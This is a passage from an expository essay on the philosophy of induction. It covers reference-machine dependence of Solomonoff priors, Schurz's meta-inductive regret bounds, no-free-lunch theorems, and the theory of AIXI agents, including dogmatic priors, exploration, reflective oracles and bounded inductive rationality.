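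Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless series of machines, each very likely to turn into the next, so the walk can move along the series and never return. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares. But if we systematically rename the output strings, we get another set that we have equally good reason to use, and Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will face this ambiguity. Flipping every symbol after the thousandth is a renaming of this kind. To prefer A to B, we would need to know something about what the strings describe, which we can't learn from the mathematics of machines.

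*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a machine as a "Schelling point", a choice they can settle on because it stands out to all of them. Each person could still write programs in a favourite language and add an interpreter for it, and if the interpreters were short, the choice of machine would matter little. A shared machine would remove disagreement within the group, but a community of "grue" speakers could agree just as easily on machine B.

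An ordinary language such as Python is easier to justify, since its designers chose operations that people had found useful. But that usefulness is evidence from past experience, so it can't also be the starting point for all learning from experience. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argues that every language has some bias, giving the examples that Turing machines favour theories about discrete cells and that English favours explanations in terms of minds.

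Another proposal requires forecasters to choose a machine before they see the data. This rules out Müller's trick. A machine's probabilities for all strings of a million symbols add up to at most 1, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can get more than 1,024 times its fair-coin probability. A machine fixed before the coin is tossed is therefore very unlikely to favour the result by more than 10 bits. But the requirement may not rule out B, because its user may also have chosen it before anyone saw an emerald.

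*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Using this measure would require knowing which devices physics allows, which we learn by induction.

### Choosing a machine as choosing a prior

Solomonoff searched for an objective machine too. In 2009 he wrote that he had long considered the dependence on a machine "a serious flaw in the concept", but by then he had come to see the choice as a necessary way of putting prior information into the theory. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* reports that he found an objective device but rejected it because it contained no such information. Carnap had similarly allowed that two reasonable people might start from different probabilities.

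Universal machines correspond exactly to mixtures with computable weights, so choosing a machine is choosing a prior. Sterkenburg writes that arguments for a natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". A subjectivist accepts this and no longer needs to refute someone who uses a different machine. But Bayes' rule leaves the choice of prior open, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to settle it. On this view, Solomonoff's theory only limits which priors a forecaster may choose.

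The limit on how much the choice matters is loose. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a lemma by Leike and Hutter which implies that adding any computable measure to a universal mixture, with suitable weights, gives another universal mixture. A forecaster who likes Laplace's rule can therefore give it all but one part in 300,000 of the weight, give the rest to a Solomonoff prior, and still be using a legitimate Solomonoff prior. Laplace's rule gives every string of ten symbols a probability of at least 1/2,772, so the original Solomonoff prior's share of the weight stays below 1 per cent for the first ten symbols, whatever they are, and her forecasts stay within one percentage point of Laplace's.

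The same construction works for any computable measure that gives every finite string a positive probability, and for any number of rounds. So for finite data, the subjectivist's version of the theory rules out little except giving a possible string probability zero. But the longer the forecaster imitates another method, the weaker her guarantee becomes. If she gives the original Solomonoff prior a weight of one part in 300,000, her regret against it is at most about 18 bits. To be sure of staying equally close to Laplace's rule for 1,000 symbols, she would have to accept a bound of about 1,011 bits.

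## What does consulting a pool of rival strategies justify?

A forecaster could avoid choosing a programming language by ignoring program lengths. She would list the methods of prediction she knows, start them all with the same weight, and adjust the weights according to their records. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has built a theory of induction on this procedure, which he calls *meta-induction*. It includes no explicit preference for simplicity, and its pool can include methods that aren't programs, such as a soothsayer whose forecasts nobody can explain. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) requires only that the forecaster can see each method's predictions and record.

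### Two steps towards justifying induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the past success of induction can't justify it, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. Schurz repeats a parody by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which someone who always expects patterns to break says that his method has failed so far, so by that method he should expect it to succeed from now on.

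Schurz's answer has two steps. The first is a proof that a forecaster who weights methods by their records in the right way will do about as well as the best of them. Like Reichenbach's defence of induction, the proof assumes nothing about the future and shows only that she couldn't do much better by following any one of the methods instead. The second step is the observation that ordinary induction, which projects patterns in events, has the best record so far. Weighting methods by their records, which Schurz calls meta-induction, therefore favours ordinary induction, and he concludes that we are justified in favouring it too.

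The second step could have turned out differently. Schurz discusses the story that King Croesus tested the Greek oracles. Schurz doubts the reported results, but if they were true, they would have been a reason to trust the oracles. He rejects prophecy because of its poor record, though he grants that nothing rules it out in advance.

### The bound for a finite pool

The proof in the first step comes from machine learning. Events, forecasts and losses are all numbers from 0 to 1, and the loss must be *convex*, which means that the loss of the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. One such loss is the distance between the forecast and the event, so a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.3 if the event is 1.

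The forecaster announces a weighted average of the methods' forecasts. A method with total loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where η is the learning rate. For m methods and n rounds, the proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the sum of these weights before they are rescaled to add up to 1.

1. The sum starts at m. After n rounds it is at least e^(−η × the best method's total loss), because the best method alone contributes that much.
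2. In each round, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−η × the forecaster's loss + η²/8) times its previous value. Convexity ensures that her loss is no more than the weighted average of the methods' losses. The term η²/8 allows for how far those losses can spread around their average.
3. After n rounds, the sum is therefore at most m × e^(−η × her total loss + η²n/8).

Combining the two limits gives

her regret against the best method ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

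A low learning rate makes the first term large because she is slow to abandon bad methods, and a high one makes the second term large because she overreacts to luck. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n), where it equals √(n ln m / 2). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and each term is about 17, so she loses at most about 34 units more than the best method, an average of 0.034 per round.

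She has to know the number of rounds in advance to choose this η. Schurz's own rule avoids this by lowering η as the rounds pass, and its regret is at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n) a round. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi 2025) describes another version, in which a method's weight is the amount by which its average success exceeds the forecaster's, or zero if the method is behind. Its regret is at most √(m/n) a round.

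| Weighting rule | Maximum regret over 1,000 rounds, 10 methods | Maximum regret over 1,000 rounds, 1,000 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, number of rounds known | 34 | 59 |
| Exponential, Schurz's falling η | 85 | 147 |
| Weight equal to the method's lead | 100 | 1,000 |

The last figure is no real guarantee, since nobody can lose more than 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds anyway. Schurz reports, however, that weights equal to a strategy's lead do slightly better than exponential weights on regular sequences and worse on irregular ones.

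These bounds grow with the number of rounds, and for distance loss no rule can avoid this growth. Suppose the events are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the pool has one method that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Any forecaster loses 500 units on average, but the luckier of the two methods loses only about 487. Sterkenburg notes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that for some convex losses, including log loss, total regret stays below a constant that depends only on the size of the pool.

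The theorem does exclude some reasonable-looking ways of consulting a pool, such as weighting each method in proportion to its success rate. If one method is always right and another is right half the time, their weights settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The forecaster then loses 1/3 whenever the second method is wrong, or about 167 units over 1,000 rounds. The exponential rule's bound for two methods over the same rounds is 19.

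Averaging also requires that the forecaster be allowed to announce a number between 0 and 1. If she has to name either 0 or 1, Schurz replaces her with a group of k forecasters and chooses their predictions so that the share who say 1 is as close as possible to the average. The group's average regret per round is then at most 1/(2k) higher than that of a single forecaster who announces the average itself. Sterkenburg finds it simpler to let a single forecaster state probabilities.

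### Infinite pools and growing pools

Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that Schurz's result covers only finite pools. The bound contains ln m, where m is the number of methods in the pool, so it becomes infinite when the pool does. Schurz replies that humans can consult only finitely many methods, and adds that a separate theorem covers infinite pools and reasoners with infinite resources.

A forecaster could extend the exponential rule to an infinite list of methods by giving them unequal starting weights. The bound against a particular method would then contain −ln(its weight) instead of ln m. But she would have to rank the methods before seeing their records, as Solomonoff's forecaster does. Schurz avoids ranking methods only by keeping the pool finite, so someone still has to decide which methods to include.

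People also invent new methods, so the pool of strategies can grow. Sterkenburg (2019) argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Schurz answers with a theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially.

The bound for a fixed pool shows why it matters how fast a pool grows. For m methods after n rounds, the bound per round is √(ln m / 2n), which shrinks to zero if ln m grows more slowly than n. It is 0.059 for 1,000 methods after 1,000 rounds, and 0.0026 for a million methods after a million rounds. However, a pool that doubles every round can include a separate method for every possible string, so one method always has a perfect record, though nobody could have known in advance which one.

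Schurz's answer seems sufficient for the mathematics, but the guarantee means less for methods that join the pool late. If a new method is an explicit rule, the forecaster can apply it to old data to work out how it would have done. She can't do this with a new soothsayer, so she can only hope to match him from the day he arrives.

### From the best record to a justified method

The premise that ordinary induction has the best record is too weak for Schurz's second step. Suppose ordinary induction has competed with nine rivals for 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.136. It has only 30 per cent of the weight if every rival has lost 10 units more than it has, and 99 per cent if every rival has lost 50 units more. In the first case, the meta-inductivist's forecasts may differ greatly from those of ordinary induction. Sterkenburg therefore suggested the stronger premise that ordinary induction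 has been so much more successful than its rivals that it now has nearly all the weight.

Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that even this isn't enough, because the argument also assumes that if one method is justified in a situation, any other method that gives about the same result there is justified too. She imagines someone who tosses a coin and happens to get the answer that careful scientific reasoning would have given. The agreement is luck and doesn't justify tossing coins.

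One could reply that meta-induction and ordinary induction don't agree by luck, since meta-induction weights ordinary induction by its past success. Henderson thinks this dependence runs in the wrong direction to justify ordinary induction. Meta-induction succeeds by using the successes of ordinary induction, whereas ordinary induction succeeds, if it does, because of how the world is structured. A justification of ordinary induction might therefore also justify meta-induction, but not the other way around.

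Henderson's objection counts against calling ordinary induction a justified method. It has less force against using ordinary induction's next forecast, because a forecaster can follow meta-induction instead, and if meta-induction gives ordinary induction 99 per cent of the weight, the two forecasts will be almost the same.

Bakshi's *identification problem* is that we can't check the record of ordinary induction until we know which methods count as ordinary induction. Sterkenburg identifies ordinary induction with the scientific method. Schurz says he doesn't need a sharp definition, because some methods clearly count and others clearly don't. He and Paul Thorn have also appealed to the philosopher John Norton's *material theory*, on which an inductive inference is good if facts about its particular subject support it.

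Bakshi answers that Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference, because a known principle about crystals supported it. But her method had no better record than its rivals at the time, so meta-induction would not have selected it. The identification problem, of deciding which methods are inductive, matters to someone who wants to answer Hume by defending induction in particular, but a forecaster can weight the methods in her pool without solving it.

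### Methods that switch tomorrow

Bakshi's second problem, *indetermination*, adapts Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds and affects the forecaster too. Suppose the pool contains ordinary induction and a method that predicted green for the first 1,000 emeralds but predicts blue for the next. Their records are identical, so they have equal weights, and the meta-inductivist gives green a probability of one half. Sterkenburg had allowed that Schurz's argument might justify following ordinary induction for now, but Bakshi concludes that it doesn't justify even that.

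Schurz first replies that nobody has ever used such methods, so they have no actual record. He concedes that one could add them to the pool and calculate the records they would have had. Tomoji Shogenji proposed adding many of them. If the pool contains ordinary induction and 99 methods that switch at different future emeralds, only one method predicts blue next, so green gets 99 per cent. Schurz rejects this because methods could switch more than once. There are 1,024 ways to predict the colours of the next ten emeralds, and half of them begin with blue, so a pool with one method for each again gives green and blue one half each.

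He prefers a theorem about switching methods. If the base methods are ordinary induction and its opposite, more than 10²³ methods switch between them ten times in 1,000 rounds, too many for anyone to track. But the natural logarithm of that number is only about 55, so the bound for a pool of all of them is still about 165 units. Schurz reports that a forecaster can get this kind of guarantee by tracking only the base methods, if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

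This limits what a forecaster can lose to grue methods over a long run, but gives her no reason to expect a green emerald tomorrow. To have such a reason, she would have to keep most grue methods out of the pool. Schurz has suggested preferring methods with low Kolmogorov complexity, but Bakshi considers this circular. Leaving a method out gives it a weight of zero, which assumes something about what will happen. Which methods count as simple also depends on the reference machine, since a machine built around grue-like predicates can make the switching method simpler.

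### From the next forecast to a generalization

Sterkenburg's phrase "for now" also raises the question of whether meta-induction can support any general conclusion. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, finds two objections in the phrase. The first is that the justification depends on present evidence and could change. Schurz accepts this because the same is true of every scientific theory. The second is that the justification covers only the next event, which he considers a genuine challenge and tries to meet.

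His target is the belief that the order of the events doesn't matter, which the predictors in de Finetti's theorem also assume. A forecaster who believes this treats distant events in the same way as the next one. Schurz sets three conditions for holding the belief:

- The meta-inductivist's own forecasts must be approximately independent of order in every test so far.
- The tests must cover many different sequences and include forecasts of distant events. Scientists can use past events for this, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart, if they didn't use them in designing the methods.
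- The pool must contain a simple inductive rule and, for each outcome, a method that always gives it a high probability.

Without the last condition, the pool could fail to reveal a change. Suppose the chance of a tornado will rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in 50 rounds. If the pool contains only the rule that projects past frequencies, its forecasts will not depend on order, but they will be wrong about the distant future. A method that always predicts tornadoes will do badly on near events and well on distant ones, which reveals the change.

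Schurz argues that if all three conditions hold, there is no practical way to do as well with forecasts that depend on order. Someone who has to act must act on some probabilities, so it is rational for her to believe the best ones available.

To show that order-dependent methods lose their weight, Schurz considers a source that produces a 1 with probability 0.7 and a pool of 100 methods, one of which misses the true probability by 0.2 in 40 per cent of rounds. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds, the simple inductive rule should have at least 11,638 times that method's weight. But he makes an algebraic error. Missing the true probability by 0.2 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected squared loss, whereas he uses 0.124. The corrected ratio is about 18. It passes 11,638 by 10,000 rounds, so his conclusion still holds but requires much more data.

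The argument also covers only periods that we can test. Schurz contrasts "all ravens are black", which biologists would assert for perhaps the next 10,000 years, with "all salt dissolves in water", which chemists assert without a time limit. No record of predictions can support the unlimited version of a generalization over the limited one. Schurz allows us to prefer the unlimited version because it is simpler to state, but only as a matter of convenience. To believe that the unlimited version is true, he says, we would need an inference to the best explanation, which requires assumptions beyond meta-induction. Justifying laws as well as forecasts therefore requires an appeal to simplicity, which the theory had left out.

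### No free lunch

A different challenge comes from David Wolpert, who is known for the no-free-lunch theorems that Rathmanner and Hutter criticized. For binary sequences under distance loss, the theorem says that all methods have the same average loss over all possible sequences. (It excludes clairvoyants, whose forecasts carry information about the next event beyond what the past contains.)

The proof uses the 2ⁿ binary strings of n symbols. Whatever the first few symbols are, half of the strings that begin with them have a 1 next and half have a 0. If all strings are equally likely, the past therefore carries no information about the next symbol, which is a 1 with probability one half. A forecast of p loses 1 − p if a 1 comes and p if a 0 comes, so its average loss is one half for every p.

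The table shows how many of the eight strings of three symbols give each total loss.

| Method | Loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 1.5 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Says 1, then repeats the last symbol | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Says 1, then the opposite of the last symbol | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always says one half | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

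For the first three methods, each level of loss occurs on the same number of strings. This illustrates a stronger version of the theorem, which applies to methods that must name a symbol. The last method matches the others only in average loss. With squared loss, even the averages differ. A forecast of one half always loses 0.25, while a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.41 on average.

The theorem is consistent with the regret bound because the bound compares the forecaster with her pool on each sequence, while the theorem compares averages over all sequences. In the coin-tossing example, she loses 500 units on average, like everyone else, and her regret stays within the bound.

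Wolpert and Schurz disagree about whether the theorem depends on a prior. Schurz says it assumes a *state-uniform* prior, on which every sequence is equally likely. This prior treats the symbols as tosses of a fair coin, so it gives almost no probability to most of the patterns we might hope to learn. For example, fewer than one in a billion binary strings of length 1,000 contain 600 or more 1s.

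Wolpert, as Schurz quotes him, denies that the theorem needs this assumption. He allows any prior over sequences and then averages uniformly over all the priors, which again makes every method equal. Schurz replies that this is the same uniform prior at a higher level. Schurz is right, because averaging uniformly over all priors gives every string of n symbols the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

Schurz's example doesn't show this, however. He takes a coin of unknown bias, treats all biases as equally likely, and finds that the probability of a 1 is 1/2. That holds for the first toss, but the probability of two 1s in a row is then 1/3 instead of 1/4. He has described Laplace's rule, which does use past tosses to predict the next one. As in Rathmanner and Hutter's urn example, the result depends on what we treat as equally likely.

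Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that treats all frequencies as equally likely, and objects that statistical physics assigns equal probability to patterns instead. Schurz answers that he favours no prior. He adds that by "prior" he means a degree of belief before any evidence, whereas the distributions in physics describe how physical systems behave.

Schurz's case against the theorem is weaker in the short run. In the long run, he says, meta-induction does better than the inferior methods on uncountably many sequences and worse on none, but the state-uniform prior gives those sequences a total probability of zero. Over a finite run, meta-induction has a small regret, which he thinks is worth accepting in order to do well in regular environments while avoiding large losses in irregular ones. This is a good reason to hedge if we think the environment might be regular, but the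 theorem shows that someone who is certain of the state-uniform prior has no such reason.

### What consultation borrows from the world

The regret bound needs no prior, and a forecaster with a finite pool can satisfy it by adjusting her weights at a suitable rate. But satisfying it doesn't show that the methods in the pool are good. If her pool consists of ten astrologers who each lose 500 units in 1,000 rounds, she can satisfy the bound and still lose 534. Schurz accepts this and recommends improving the pool as well as consulting it. The methods, and the record that favours ordinary induction, have to come from experience. She can't use experience to choose between methods that have agreed on everything so far, so she has to decide how many grue methods to admit before she can expect a green emerald.

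## What is left when the reasoner must act as well as predict?

The regret bound compares methods on the same sequence of symbols. Once a forecaster has seen the symbols, she can work out what any rival would have lost on them. Someone who chooses a medical treatment or a chess move can't do this, because she sees only what follows from the choice she made.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter introduced *AIXI*, a model that extends Solomonoff's theory to agents. In each round, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the past and the agent's latest action. AIXI uses a mixture of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. In the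 usual version, environments with shorter programs get more weight.

A policy's value in an environment is its expected total reward there, with distant rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its value in the mixture is the weighted average

V(P) = w(1)V₁(P) + w(2)V₂(P) + …

where w(i) is the weight of environment i and Vᵢ(P) is the value of policy P in it. AIXI is a policy that makes this sum as large as possible. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each round, as it does in prediction, and AIXI takes the first step of whatever plan is best under the new weights. No program can compute AIXI.

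### Rewards the agent never sees

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.4. The agent considers two possible environments. In the generous environment, which it gives a weight of 0.3, the right lever always gives a reward of 1. In the trap environment, which it gives a weight of 0.7, the first pull of the right lever gives no reward and permanently ends rewards from both levers.

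Always pulling left is worth 0.4. Pulling right is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent pulls left. Both environments are certain to give 0.4 for pulling left, so the weights stay the same and the agent makes the same choice every round. If the environment is generous, the agent earns 0.6 less per round than it would by pulling right.

A forecaster with these weights would have at most 1.7 bits of regret against the hypothesis with a weight of 0.3. Whenever her two hypotheses disagree about the next symbol, that symbol is evidence about which is right. The agent's hypotheses disagree only about an action it never takes, so nothing it observes is evidence about which is right.

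Changing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. An agent that never pulls right loses 0.6 per round in the generous environment, and one that pulls right even once loses 0.4 per round from then on in the trap. So no policy, even a randomised one, can keep its regret in both environments growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

One guarantee carries over from prediction. Leike shows that if the true environment is in the mixture, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. The agent with the levers correctly expects 0.4 a round, but it may never learn how much more it could earn with a different policy.

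### A machine that fixes the policy

Solomonoff's theory allows a prior that puts a weight of 0.7 on the trap, and it allows much worse. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy P, any universal mixture and any number ε above zero, there is another universal mixture under which P's next action is the only optimal one after every history that meets two conditions: the agent has followed P so far, and the original mixture gives a value above ε to continuing with P.

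The proof constructs an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture while the agent follows P, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The new mixture gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent follows P, so their relative weights stay the same. If ε is 0.1, the punishing environment has 10/11 of the total weight. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, while following P is worth more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because the threat of punishment keeps the agent following an arbitrary doctrine.

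This change makes little difference to prediction, since a forecaster who used the new mixture would never fall more than 4.3 bits behind one who used the original. Leike and Hutter also estimate that the altered reference machine needs about four extra bits to imitate the original. To imitate the altered machine, the original needs roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe the original machine, the policy and ε. The constant in the invariance theorem is therefore modest for a policy as simple as "always pull left", yet the agent's behaviour can change completely. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

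Even a prediction task can go wrong if the reasoner treats its predictions as actions. Suppose AIXI has to name the next symbol and earns 1 for each correct answer. A policy that gets every third symbol right earns 1/3 on average, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following it, even though random guessing would do better. Solomonoff's forecaster assumes that its forecasts don't affect the symbols. AIXI doesn't assume this, so it can expect a different guess to end all rewards. If AIXI maximized only the next reward, this expectation would have no effect and it would learn to predict well.

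Leike and Hutter prove more for an agent that cares only about its first m rounds. For any policy, some machine makes that policy the only optimal one during those rounds. Another machine makes every policy optimal. If there are two possible actions, this machine reads m random bits before running an environment's program, and it switches the agent's action in each round whose bit is 1. The program then receives random actions whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value.

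### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A defender of AIXI could look for a standard that doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, states that AIXI is Pareto optimal and recommends treating that property as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

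Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that includes all those in AIXI's mixture, so the condition excludes nothing. Leike's thesis extends the result to randomised policies and to any class that includes all computable environments. Suppose that policy Q does better than policy P in some environment. Their actions must first differ after some history. A simple environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. P does better than Q there, so Q doesn't do at least as well as P in every environment. A program can compute this environment even if no program can compute P, because the environment only has to store one finite history and one action.

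Pareto optimality is a weak standard for forecasters too. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal mixture meets it, but under log loss every forecaster whose probabilities add up to 1 also meets it, because a rival that gives one string of n symbols a higher probability must give another a lower one. Forecasters also have the regret bound, but AIXI has no such guarantee.

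Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by V(P), a policy's average value across all environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter show that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The choice of machine can also bring the score for doing nothing arbitrarily close to the highest. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

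These results mean that the prior matters far more for an agent than for a forecaster. A forecaster can check her hypotheses' predictions against each new symbol, so her starting weights matter less and less. An agent can check only what its hypotheses imply about the actions it takes, so its starting odds on everything else can last forever. An agent that maximises expected reward will not persist with a policy that it expects to earn almost nothing when it sees a better one. But any computable policy that keeps earning more than that is optimal on some machine, so the choice of machine determines nearly all of what AIXI does.

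### Adding exploration

The trouble also arises without contrived machines. Laurent Orseau proved that an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments will fail to learn the best behaviour in some of them, whatever its starting weights. He called this the *good enough effect*. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the alternative leads through a stretch without rewards so long that the agent gives little weight to what comes after it. If the agent kept trying the alternative, it would learn to expect almost nothing from it. The agent never gives the true environment less than its starting weight, so it would expect more from the safe action. It must therefore stop trying the alternative at some point. Another computable environment looks the same up to that point and then starts giving 1 for the alternative. There the agent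 never discovers the change, and from then on it gets 1/2 less per round than it could.

Agents that explore more can avoid this. *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. In the lever example, it has a 30 per cent chance of drawing the generous environment each time, so it has a 97 per cent chance of pulling the right lever within ten draws. Leike proves that in every environment in the mixture, the expected gap in future value between Thompson sampling and the best policy tends to zero. This holds for any positive starting weights, so the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run. *BayesExp*, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. Its average gap also tends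 to zero, provided that the number of rounds it looks ahead doesn't grow too quickly.

This standard is strange, however, because it compares the agent with the best policy *from the same point on*. In the trap, an agent that has pulled the right lever earns nothing, but no policy could now do better, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as a success. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long learning takes.

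Leike proves that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the agent can recover from any mistake and its discounting of future rewards meets some conditions. The regret bound for prediction doesn't need the assumption that the world allows such recovery.

### Players who model each other

When the environment contains other agents, the mixture may leave out the true environment. Suppose two players repeatedly play the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round a player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player has a mixture over the strategies the other might use, and plays the best reply to it. Game theorists say that a mixture contains a *grain of truth* if it gives some weight to the other player's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993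 that if both players' mixtures contain a grain of truth, play converges to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

The condition is hard to meet because the other player's actual strategy is a best reply to a mixture. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever, except for one that never defects first. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set.

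The set can be enlarged to include *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player may defect because she expects her opponent to defect soon, but if he might be playing tit-for-tat, it can be worth cooperating again afterwards. No strategy in the enlarged set defects first and cooperates later, so her best reply may be outside it. Two players who reason this way may each be using a strategy that the other has ruled out.

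AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. It can learn any environment that a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore generally missing from the mixture, and the theorems about learning don't apply to that world.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

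A program can query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

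Putnam's recipe for defeating a predictor is a program of this kind. If the recipe has to consult the same oracle as the predictor, the predictor can settle on a probability of one half. The recipe then produces random symbols, which no other predictor with that oracle could predict better. A mixture over everything that programs can compute with the oracle can therefore be one of the predictors it mixes. The corresponding set of policies includes all the computable ones and best replies to mixtures over the set. Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to games with larger sets of actions.

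A grain of truth is still not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but both are earning something, so dogmatic priors can keep them playing this way forever. Players who use Thompson sampling instead converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment with several agents.

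### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's mixture of hypotheses covers the environment but treats the agent's own actions as outside inputs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. A reflective oracle ensures that the true universe can be in the mixture.

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what others will choose. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once. In standard game theory, each should defect, because its choice has no effect on the other's. But an agent that predicts itself can reason that its copy will do whatever it does, so it expects both to cooperate if it cooperates and both to defect if it defects. This reasoning is an instance of *evidential decision theory*, the rule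 of choosing the action that would be the best news about the world.

Meulemans and colleagues derive this sense of similarity from the preference for short programs. A universe whose agents share a program takes fewer bits to describe than one whose agents are unrelated, so it gets more weight. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe.

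Cooperation may require more than a little information. Suppose each agent gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s, the expected value of cooperating is 0.75s and that of defecting is 1 − 0.75s. The agent should therefore cooperate only if s is above 2/3, and the initial value of s depends on the reference machine. The agents also converge only to a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody tries.

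### Promises and tests

A different approach is to require experiments directly. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) first criticize Bayesian decision theory for assuming logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For a bet on a remote digit of pi, the theory implies only that the agent should bet according to what the digit is. The assumption also leads to contradictions when payoffs depend on the agent's own choice.

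Their example is an agent that can accept an offer or decline it and take a sure payment of 1/2. The offer pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, declines it, and 0 if the program accepts. Suppose the agent knows what it will choose and always chooses the better option. If it knows it will decline, the offer is worth 1, so it should accept. If it knows it will accept, the offer is worth 0, so it should decline.

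Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward in each problem. The pool might contain, for example, all hypotheses that a program can compute within some time limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions:

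- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to test it by taking the options it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, which is the total reward in the tests minus the total promised, falls without limit.

Suppose each problem offers a choice between a sure payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of pi is a 1 and nothing otherwise. Assume that half the digits are 1s and that neither the agent nor any hypothesis has the computing power to predict them better than chance.

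1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate is at least as high as the sure payment.
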